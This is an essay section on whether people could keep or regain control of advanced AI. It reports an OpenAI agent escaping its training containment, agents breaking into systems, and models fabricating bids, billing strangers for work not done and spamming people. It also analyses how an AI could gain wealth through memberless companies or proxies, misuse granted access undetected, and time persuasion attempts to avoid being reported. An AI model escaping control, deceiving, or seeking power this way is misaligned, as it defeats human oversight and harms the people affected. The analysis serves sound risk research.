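On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training exercise found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to question an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

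OpenAI had announced a rule for such cases only a month earlier. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), staff had 30 minutes to establish that an alert was a false alarm, and otherwise had to pause the run immediately. The company noticed the problem quickly but still overshot its own limit by about two hours.

OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. It could decide this alone. It lost eleven days of work on those models and abandoned the run in question, planning a new one. Customers hardly needed a substitute, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's public programming interface kept running, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). In the same month OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because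 it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to its head of safety systems, quoted in Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). This was also relatively easy to do, since no customer yet depended on the model.

OpenAI now has a faster way to stop a research model. *Control Room* describes a central system that halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A research job needs permission each time it requests more output, and the system refuses once someone has marked the job for stopping. Output doesn't stop immediately because the system stores recent permissions for a short time. If the system itself breaks down, the output stops too. Stopping a job doesn't depend on researchers remembering to build a stop function into their own programs.

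The 35 seconds start only after a person or the monitoring system decides to stop the job. They also apply only to research, and services for the public have separate shutdown arrangements, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026). Between research and release, OpenAI's employees use new models in their ordinary work, and the models can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, treats this internal use as a large change in risk and relies less on isolation from that point on. The fastest shutdown therefore covers the stage at which stopping a model disrupts the fewest people.

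In its 2025 essay, MIRI wrote that nothing like an off switch existed for advanced AI. OpenAI now has something like one for its research jobs. But MIRI was imagining a president ordering every AI lab to shut down at once, and one company's switch doesn't give a president that power.

California's freeway ban on Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, is a better test of whether outsiders can take back authority. On November 11 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit. Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass a police traffic break, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The restriction covers driverless testing as well as paid rides, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*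 (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

People had allowed Waymo's cars onto freeways, and the department withdrew that permission after the cars drove badly there. Neither step involved hacking, and the department didn't need Waymo's consent or any access to its software. Within days Waymo had stopped freeway rides in other states as well. The order caused little disruption because Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars could still use ordinary streets, and passengers in a hurry could find a human driver.

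The US government's decision in February to bar Anthropic from its contracts, described in the previous section, shows a customer using the same kind of power. The government issued its order in a day, although removing a model from offices that already use it presumably takes longer. Rivals such as OpenAI were ready to take Anthropic's place. The order hurt Anthropic, which lost the business, and any office that had built its work around Anthropic's model. But the government was replacing one company's AI with another's, so it remained just as dependent on AI. It was also punishing a supplier for insisting on limits, which shows that the power to remove AI systems can also push out the more cautious companies.

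These stops worked because a single company, regulator or customer could act without anyone else's agreement. They also caused little disruption compared with switching off a hospital's AI, let alone a country's. None of them shows whether people could remove an AI that much of the economy relies on.

People got less far when several parties had to agree. After OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. Siddiqui (2026) thought this could be hard to agree on, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a slowdown. But President Trump said that the US would not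 be "putting on brakes" while it was ahead of China, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The call itself helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot.

This looks a lot like the gridlock that MIRI's essay predicts. It doesn't prove that people would fail to agree in a clear emergency, because nobody had shown that the models of 2026 were about to take over. By the essay's reasoning, though, the emergency will never be clear, because some respectable expert will always be willing to argue that one more step is safe, and able to point to the money it would make and the lives it would save.

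### Which condition fails first?

If people lose control by drift, the first obstacle to taking it back will probably be that they can't agree to do so. Much of the evidence is in plain view, so they can notice what is happening. Early on they could also reverse it easily, but they have little reason to, because the AI is useful and harmless. By the time some of them are worried, others have jobs, savings or medical treatment that depend on it, and some users may have grown attached to the model. Meanwhile, the people who could do the work without AI retire or forget how. Each year of argument makes removing the AI more disruptive, which gives more people a reason to oppose removal.

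People may well keep the legal right to stop the system long after stopping it has become unthinkable. A parliament, for example, could still have the power to ban an AI even if its members would no longer seriously consider doing so.

If a misaligned AI is waiting for its chance, the first problem is that people don't notice. OpenAI's monitoring caught the agent in September when it reached the internet, which crossed a boundary. An AI that uses only the access people gave it crosses no such boundary, and its record looks good.

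Victims don't always notice even break-ins. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and the authorities heard about it only in September. According to 北京商报, two companies whose systems Anthropic's models entered during security tests didn't know until Anthropic told them. Misuse of granted access should be even harder to spot, since the logs would record an authorised user taking authorised actions.

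### Keeping a way back

One way to protect agreement is to get it in advance. Under OpenAI's August rule, staff had to stop a run unless they could clear the alert, and Waymo has to fix its cars before they return to California's freeways. In both cases, the default is to stop when there is doubt. A government could do the same by letting an AI's authority over welfare payments, for example, expire every two years. People who wanted to keep the arrangement would then have to win the argument, whereas in the essay's scenario the people who want to end it have to. Renewal could become a formality, like the signature of a manager who approves 500 recommendations a day. A rule to stop is also not much use if the shutdown mechanism fails, as the events of September 20 showed.

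Narrow permissions make authority easier to take back. California could ban Waymo from freeways without banning it from the streets, so the state didn't have to show that driverless cars were dangerous everywhere. A firm that lets one AI run its payroll, purchasing and hiring through a single account can't revoke its access to one without revoking its access to all three. Narrow permissions also make some misuse easier to detect and block, because the AI would have to hack something to do it. An AI that may only pay invoices would have to break into the payroll system to change anyone's salary, and security software might catch the break-in. An AI with permission to do both could misuse the payroll without setting off any alarm.

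Removing an AI system is less disruptive if fallback staff can take over its work. They need practice, so a hospital might run a ward without AI for one week a year, like a fire drill. This is expensive because the hospital pays people to do something that AI does better, and patients may even die as a result. Firms will be tempted to drop the staff and the drills if their rivals have neither, so regulators would probably have to require both of everyone.

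Having several suppliers made the biggest difference in the hospital example, and AI may make it easier to switch between them. According to MIRI's essay, AI can convert the old data and rebuild the surrounding systems when people change software. The essay gives this as a reason people will keep moving to the strongest model, but easier switching also makes any particular model easier to remove. Switching doesn't help if the replacement is misaligned too, and it could be, because companies train their models in similar ways. The hospital would then still need the doctors.

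## Could an AI acquire decisive wealth by legal means?

An AI with its own money could rent computers, hire staff and carry on elsewhere if a company withdrew the AI's permissions. To gain decisive wealth legally, it would have to earn, keep and reinvest money, buy computing power and labour, and finally turn its wealth into political or physical power. Its wealth would be decisive only if it could keep operating after governments wanted it to stop.

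### What the law lets an AI own

Under US law, an AI can't own anything in its own name. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) explains that AI systems are the property of the companies that create them, and that a contract an AI makes for itself is unenforceable at best. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that explicitly rule out legal personhood for AI.

An AI can still do a lot in somebody else's name. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases through accounts their users connect. If a Dot buys a coffee machine, the user owns the machine and owes the money.

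The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that an AI could get most of the benefits of ownership without any change in the law. His method, described in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), uses the limited liability company (LLC), a type of US company whose members can write most of its internal rules. Somebody sets up an LLC, writes an agreement under which the company does whatever a piece of software decides, and then resigns as its only member. The company is still a legal person, so it can own a house, sign contracts and sue, but only the software is running it. Bitcoin makes this easier because software can hold and spend it without a bank. The software needn't be intelligent or conscious, and Bayern notes in *Autonomous Organizations* that for many purposes the system needn't even be software.

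State law often dissolves a company that has no members, and a court might refuse to recognise one. Bayern (2019) replies that the founders could keep one nominal member whose contract forbids changing the agreement, or thousands of members who can act only unanimously. One permissive jurisdiction might also be enough, because courts elsewhere generally apply the law of a company's home jurisdiction to its internal affairs. Bayern accepts in *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, author of Autonomous Organizations* (Cambridge University Press, 2021) that everything in law is open to dispute, but says regulators would find it very hard to prevent such companies.

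Paperwork alone probably won't stop an AI from controlling property through a company. But somebody has to set up the company, and other people can refuse to deal with it. For example, banks generally have to identify a person behind a company account. The forum post *Legal Personhood Corporate Ownership and Formation* describes another possible route. Some US states allow companies in which the holders of digital tokens vote on decisions, and an AI that can hold tokens may already be able to take part.

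| Step | What an AI can do now | What a person or company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Earn money | Sell things, haggle with suppliers, take payments | Open the accounts, and answer for any fraud |
| Hold it | Control cryptocurrency or run a company's account | Own the money, or set up a company that follows the AI |
| Reinvest it | Choose investments and place orders | Hold the shares and property, and leave the profits in |
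| Buy computing power and labour | Rent servers, interview and manage staff | Be the customer and the legal employer |
| Turn it into power | Plan a campaign, draft a law, design a factory | Vote, hold office, command police and soldiers |

### How well do AI systems earn money?

AI models do quite well at running simulated businesses. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the rankings with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

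Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. The best model made about a quarter of that. The record has been rising by about $822 a month. At that pace, AI would need almost five more years to match the human estimate, though a straight line is a crude way to predict AI progress. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also acted dishonestly while setting a record, fabricating supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds.

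Real shops have been harder for AI to run. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It lost money at first, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs then switched to newer models, added tools such as a customer database, and made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

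Claudius still needed a lot of help. People stocked the shelves, and a person had to approve every purchase. Claudius was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans onion futures. After hearing about shoplifting, it tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. To get rich legally, an AI has to avoid many mistakes like these or have people who catch them.

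Andon Labs later gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop in San Francisco. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after forgetting the policy it had written. By September, Luna had $60,000 left and its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). One clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist.

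Agents do worst when they have to invent a business. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real companies on November 30, 2026. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each company had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The models had 77 hours and no human help. They could not solicit strangers, and they had to offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

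新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that all 15 companies started by AI models lost money. They made 12 sales, 11 of them by Claude, for $698 in revenue. Claude Fable 5.2 lost an average of $203 per company. One of its ideas, same-day funeral programmes, sold twice and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first because it lost only $89 per company. It had concluded that doing nothing would be the most profitable choice, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data.

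AI models did no better in a test with fewer rules. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. One billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and another harvested the email addresses of about 780 job seekers and spammed them.

Most human founders would also achieve nothing in three days, and the sums were tiny. Still, the results give little support to the idea that a current AI could turn a little money into a fortune on its own. The agents did better in businesses where people had already supplied a location, a product and customers. A far more capable AI might not need that help.

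### How fast could a fortune grow?

Suppose an AI somehow gets control of $10 million and doubles it every year. World wealth is about $500 trillion and grows by 5% a year. The time *t* until the fortune reaches a share *s* of the total is

*t* = ln(*s* × *W* / *F*) / ln((1 + *g*) / (1 + *w*))

where *F* is the fortune at the start, *W* is world wealth at the start, *g* and *w* are their yearly growth rates, and ln is the natural logarithm. For a share of 1%, the answer is a little over 20 years.

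The $500 trillion is a reasonable round number. Credit Suisse and UBS put household wealth at about $454 trillion at the end of 2022, and growth of 5% a year since then would bring it to about $550 trillion. The exact figure matters much less than the growth rate, since starting from $600 trillion would add less than four months.

| Yearly growth of the AI's fortune | Years until it reaches 1% of world wealth |
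|---|---|
| 20% | 98 |
| 30% | 61 |
| 50% | 37 |
| 100% | 20 |
| 200% | 12.5 |

How soon an AI's fortune became decisive would depend on how much faster it grew than world wealth. Growiec and Prettner think the world economy could grow by 20–30% a year once machines can do all the work. If world wealth grew by 25% a year, a fortune that doubled every year would take 28 years to increase its share of that wealth about 500,000-fold, and one that grew by 50% a year would take 72.

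No fortune could keep doubling for that long, because its rate of return would fall as it grew. GPT-6 Astra multiplied its $500 by 31 in a simulated year, but it had one vending machine, and nobody would expect it to turn $500 million into $15 billion the same way. A large investor soon uses up the best opportunities and has to accept worse ones. Large orders also move prices against the buyer, and rivals copy whatever works. The Medallion fund, run by the trading firm Renaissance Technologies, reportedly earned about 66% a year before fees for three decades, but the firm kept the fund to around $10 billion and paid out the profits instead of letting them compound.

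In the last year of the example, the AI would have to make a profit of almost $7 trillion. In a more believable version, the AI doubles its money every year for ten years, reaching $10 billion, and then earns 20% a year, about what Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway managed over six decades. It would then need another 50 years to reach 1%, so people would have 60 years to notice it.

An AI could reach decisive wealth sooner by starting with more money. With $1 billion instead of $10 million, the doubling fortune would need only 13 years. But an AI is unlikely to have $1 billion unless people put it in charge of that much, in which case most of its progress toward decisive wealth would have come from people handing it control of money.

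### Who would keep the profits?

If many firms can rent equally good AI, competition should push down an AI's profits just as it would push down AI wages. To keep earning more than its rivals, an AI would need something they lack, such as better abilities or a resource they can't buy.

Growiec and Prettner give a reason to think one AI could stay ahead. Software can be copied perfectly at almost no cost, so the best AI can run on all the hardware it can get. It can use its earnings to get more hardware and improve itself, and small differences in ability may compound until it dominates the others. This seems possible if one developer has a large lead and keeps its AI to itself. If several developers are close together, or sell access to everyone, competition should remove most of the excess profit.

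The owners are a more immediate obstacle, since whatever an AI earns is theirs by default. They can spend it on yachts.

But an AI can direct money without owning it. Fund managers have influence because they choose where other people's money goes. An AI that manages a fund for a satisfied owner could use it to back companies that suit the AI's own aims, as long as they made decent profits. This would misuse the access the AI was granted, and the owner could stop it at any time, but would first have to suspect something.

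An AI could also have willing people own its wealth on paper. They would have full legal title, so they could keep the money, and the AI could hardly sue them. It would have to rely on pay, loyalty or the threat of cutting off future profits. Bayern's memberless company would avoid this problem, so it matters more for an AI that has already made money than for one that is just starting.

### Turning money into power

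Even the end of the 20-year example isn't a takeover. One percent of world wealth is about $5 trillion at today's values, which is less than the US government spends every year. BlackRock, the largest asset manager, invests more than twice as much for its clients, and it doesn't rule any country.

The AI's influence would depend heavily on what it bought. If it spread its money over thousands of companies, it would have a little influence over each. But governments would have to bargain with it if it owned most of the world's advanced chip factories, or the only firms that could maintain a country's power grid. It might get that leverage with far less than 1%.

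Money also buys political influence. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Citizens United* (2010), US companies can spend unlimited amounts on independent political advertising. The 2024 federal elections cost about $16 billion, and $5 trillion is roughly 300 times that. But spending doesn't reliably win elections. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion on the 2020 Democratic primaries and won only the American Samoa caucus.

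To get physical power, the AI could buy land, data centres and robots, and hire security guards. But states restrict who may own heavy weapons, and they would quickly notice a private army. The AI would probably do better to become a supplier that armies depend on, though it would then be relying on handover again.

Governments can meanwhile tax, freeze or seize the AI's fortune. A 50% tax on profits would cut yearly growth from 100% to 50% and lengthen the 20 years to 37. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. A nuclear power couldn't prevent that, so a company run by software presumably couldn't either. Shares and land titles are recorded in registers that states control, and data centres are physical sites that states can find. Cryptocurrency is harder to seize, but the AI has to spend it on things that are easier to seize.

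None of this helps if governments don't want to act. Prosecutors can't bring charges over a fortune made legally, so a legislature might have to change the law first. By then, the state could depend on taxes from AI-run businesses, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, and shutting them down might mean cutting pensions and hospitals. A fortune spread over many countries would be safer still, because each government would be tempted to wait for the others to act and then invite the businesses in.

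Still, financial records would make the AI's growing wealth unusually easy to track, and people have limited large private fortunes before, as when the US government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. For the AI to succeed, people would have to watch its wealth grow for decades and keep concluding that it wasn't a threat.

### Would an AI that can trade have less reason to seize power?

Salib and Goldstein think the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them. They argue that this would make conflict less likely, though it seems like it would help an AI that wants to take over.

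Salib and Goldstein first consider what happens if the law stays as it is. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it will want to switch the AI off or retrain it. Either would stop the AI from pursuing its goals, so it has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to attack it. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to mutual attack. Some invented payoffs illustrate this, with the AI's payoff first in each pair.

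| | People keep the peace | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| The AI keeps the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| The AI attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Threatening the AI with punishment changes little, because it already expects to lose everything. Promising not to switch it off doesn't work well either, because people might break the promise once the AI became more capable, and the AI would know that. The two sides can't rely on a peace treaty, because if one side wiped out the other, the side that was wiped out couldn't sue.

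Humans and AIs could, however, make small deals. People might provide computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease, and a court could enforce a deal that small. Each deal leaves both sides a little better off, and over many years the gains add up to far more than either could get from a war. If trade is worth 4 points to each side in the example, lasting peace is worth 7, compared with 5 for a surprise attack. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking (1 instead of 0). Trade therefore makes peace stable once each side trusts the other to keep it, but doesn't guarantee that they will develop that trust.

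People also need to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that people may have it for longer than many expect, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than any typist still gains by hiring a typist, since an hour of legal work is worth more than an hour of typing. Similarly, an AI that is better than people at everything might still pay them for some tasks, to free its own time for more valuable ones.

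That shows that trading with people can be better for the AI than ignoring them, but not that it is better than taking what they have. If human work becomes worth so little by comparison that trade gives the AI only 1 point, the AI gets 4 points from peace and still gets 5 from attacking. People also own land, energy and computers, which they could sell or rent out, but an AI might prefer to take these.

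Property rights would also remove some of the obstacles above. The AI would no longer need an owner or a cooperative founder, and it could sue a partner who stole the money. It could trade peacefully for 30 years and attack once it was sure to win. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights are "not a panacea" and that many routes to catastrophic conflict would remain. They see the rights as a foundation for legal duties. A court can fine an AI that owns property, but an AI that expects to be switched off whatever it does has nothing to lose by breaking the law.

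The proposal looks most promising for a moderately powerful AI, one that could do serious damage but would probably lose a war. Such an AI has good reason to prefer a legal income to risking a war, and people could still enforce the rules against it. But it could use the income to become stronger, so people would have to limit how much it can own before it has enough money to fight the limit.

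## How far can AI persuasion move people?

An AI with a legally acquired fortune would still need people to sign documents for it, and it would need its owners and governments not to take the money. It might be able to persuade them. In 2023 Sam Altman predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change people's beliefs or actions more than the best human persuaders can. According to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), AI has now reached that level in experiments, but there is little sign of it elsewhere.

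### From changing an opinion to giving up power

Suppose an AI is trying to take control of a city's water supply. It could try to make residents view automated utilities more favourably. It could get some of them to take a small action, such as signing a petition or giving a few pounds to a campaign. It could win lasting loyalty from a few, who would still support it after a scandal. Or it could persuade the chief engineer to hand over the controls and give up the manual override, even though colleagues had warned the engineer that it might try this.

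These tasks get harder in that order. A resident loses nothing by changing an opinion or changing it back. Loyalty has to last for years despite what friends, rivals and newspapers say. The engineer has the most to lose, expects an attempt at persuasion, and can ask other people before deciding.

A takeover doesn't necessarily need all four. If people lose control by drift, they delegate for their own reasons and nobody has to persuade them. An AI that waits for its chance mainly needs people to keep believing it is safe, which is only an opinion and one they would like to hold anyway. An AI that seeks power through politics needs loyal supporters as well. Only an AI that wants something people are actively protecting has to win over a guarded decision-maker, and it could avoid even that by finding someone with the same authority who is less careful.

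### What one conversation can do

Most of the evidence concerns opinions. In a 2025 study, researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had 19 models argue with tens of thousands of people in the UK about several hundred political issues. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that the conversations moved opinion by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. They were 41–52% more effective than a single written message. Bigger models were more persuasive, but extra training for persuasion made more difference, as did telling the model to fill its answers with facts. Tailoring the arguments to a person's attitudes and background achieved little. This somewhat eases the worry that an AI could find and exploit each person's weak spots, though it can learn little about someone in a short chat.

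Another 2025 study tested AI persuasion during election campaigns. Trump supporters who spent about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters who talked to a pro-Trump one moved more than two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven newer models with standard campaign advertisements in experiments on 19,145 people. Overall, the models were more persuasive than the advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

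*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with expert human persuaders, a much harder test than beating an advertisement. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy stances, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated the stance again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each shift against a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

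Most of the human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The best in each skilled group won up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
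| 87 top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Of the people who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

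The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Whether the claims were true mattered much less. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

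The AI's persuasion was superhuman, but only in a limited way. It won by saying more in the time available, and nothing in the results suggests that it found words people can't resist. A minister who takes a week over a decision and has staff to check the facts should be harder to persuade this way.

Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants in the opinion experiments, typically ten months after their conversation. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. It is still impressive that a 15-minute conversation had any effect after that long. The researchers leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. If they did, ten conversations would leave a shift of 19 points,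 but later conversations would presumably repeat a lot of the earlier ones.

AI can also persuade people to give away small sums. In the last of Hackenburg's experiments, 2,888 people had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21 pence. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI still had a detectable effect.

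*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. It also found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so how much a conversation changes people's minds doesn't reliably predict how much it changes what they do. An employee who has been persuaded by an AI about immigration isn't necessarily more likely to give it a password.

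### Getting people to listen

In all these experiments, people had agreed to have the conversation, and most were paid for it. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion".

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary life. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used a normal chatbot, and the third used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

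The covert chatbot could try to persuade users only when economic policy came up, and few people discuss that with a chatbot. An AI seeking more authority at work would have more opportunities, because its users regularly ask it which tasks it can handle and whether its output needs checking. The experiment is therefore good evidence against secret mass persuasion on an ordinary political issue, but weaker evidence about whether an AI could persuade people to give it more authority.

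Political campaigns have the same problem getting people's attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, in which a voter first receives a message and then accepts it. According to Simon, persuading one voter cost $48–75 with AI and about $100 with traditional methods once the study included the cost of reaching people. That saving would be useful to a campaign but would hardly transform politics.

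Some campaigns tried AI in the 2026 US midterm elections. One used chatbots to canvass by text message, and Tadepalli reports that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. If everyone who replied moved by 13 points, as in the experiments, the average shift across all the voters the campaign texted would be about 0.2 points. That could still decide a very close election, though most of the shift would fade within a year.

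Tadepalli also notes that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, and that polls then underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because many other things affect elections and an advertisement can't respond to the viewer. Foreign influence campaigns have also done badly, at least with the models of 2024. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many of these operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else did.

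A takeover that depended on persuading whole populations would therefore need both good arguments and a way to keep people's attention for years. An AI that controlled a social media platform's recommendations would have a way to do that, but Tadepalli explicitly leaves that case aside. An AI might get that control through a handover, in which case persuasion would be a way of using power it already had.

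### Persuading the few who matter

An AI might need to persuade only a few powerful people rather than a population, such as those who can sign a contract for an army's software or release a model's weights. An AI that works for these people already has their attention. Yoshua Bengio and co-authors pointed out in 2025 that influence has more effect where power is concentrated.

Whether persuasion helps the AI depends heavily on how people divide authority. Suppose it has a 10% chance of persuading any one of five officials. If any one of them can grant its request alone, the chance that at least one agrees is 41%. If all five have to agree, the chance is 1 in 100,000. The second figure is too low because real colleagues influence one another, and an official who hears that four others have agreed may not look very hard at the request.

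Failed attempts are also dangerous for the AI, because an official who refuses may report it. Let *p* be the chance that an official agrees, and *r* the chance that one who refuses raises the alarm. If the AI approaches one official after another until somebody either agrees or reports it, its chance of success is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *r*)

If each person an AI asks has a 10% chance of agreeing, and half of refusals lead to a report, the AI has an 18% chance of getting someone to agree before it is reported. If the request seems ordinary and only 5% of refusals lead to a report, that chance rises to 69%. An AI would therefore do better with small, ordinary requests than with an eloquent argument that it deserves to be free.

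*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum essay, argues that a superintelligent AI could take over a country through human proxies. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon all gained enormous power with only human abilities, so an AI that chose and advised such a person could presumably do the same. Most people with such ambitions fail, but the AI could back several and concentrate on those who made progress. According to the essay, the most obvious targets are the heads of AI companies, who already expect AI to turn out well and, like anyone, are biased towards what they helped create. Their models also write code that runs almost everywhere.

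People have risen this way, but there is much less historical evidence on whether anyone can plan it. Backing several candidates makes the AI less dependent on luck, but gives more people a chance to expose it. A successful proxy would also control police and soldiers, and might have no further use for the AI. One commenter asks what an AI that still needed people to run the world would do with its influence. Another replies that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the deployment of robots that could replace people, and only then take over.

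The evidence on lasting loyalty is mostly anecdotal. The essay points to users so absorbed in a chatbot that they damaged their own lives, and concedes that they are probably more mentally ill than average. These cases show that people can become strongly attached to a chatbot, but not that an AI can choose a useful person and create that attachment on purpose.

In the best-known attempts to persuade a guarded decision-maker, a human played the part of the AI. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation that became MIRI, began playing a game over text chat as an AI locked in a box. The other player was a gatekeeper who was determined not to let the AI out but had to keep talking for at least two hours. Yudkowsky won three of five games and kept his methods secret.

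At most, the games show that some people who feel sure they would refuse can change their minds. Five games is a tiny sample, the gatekeepers were volunteers who found the idea interesting, and releasing an imaginary AI harms nobody. Outsiders can't read the conversations, so they can't tell whether his arguments would have worked on someone guarding a real AI. He might have told gatekeepers that losing the game would make other people take the danger seriously.

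Ryan Greenblatt doubts that AI could rapidly persuade people against their own interests. The AI systems in his takeover scenario are patient and hardly need to. He told 80,000 Hours that people in that scenario might stay deluded indefinitely, and that they would be delighted to hear everything they come to believe.

The experiments fit a story like Greenblatt's better than one in which an AI talks its way past its guards. They show that AI can shift loosely held opinions and get small favours from some of the people it talks to, and a patient AI could use both. They didn't test whether AI can make a well-advised person give up something important, so they aren't evidence either way on that.

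### Persuasion that nobody planned

AI persuasion could also do great damage even if no AI wants power. In *Persuasion Tools*, written before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo (2020) considers programs that analyse an audience, select what people read, argue with them directly, or coach a human speaker. Political and religious movements would use such tools to win converts and keep their members faithful. The biggest movements would have the most money and data, so their tools would improve fastest. The likely result is fewer and stronger ideologies, whose followers rarely change their minds.

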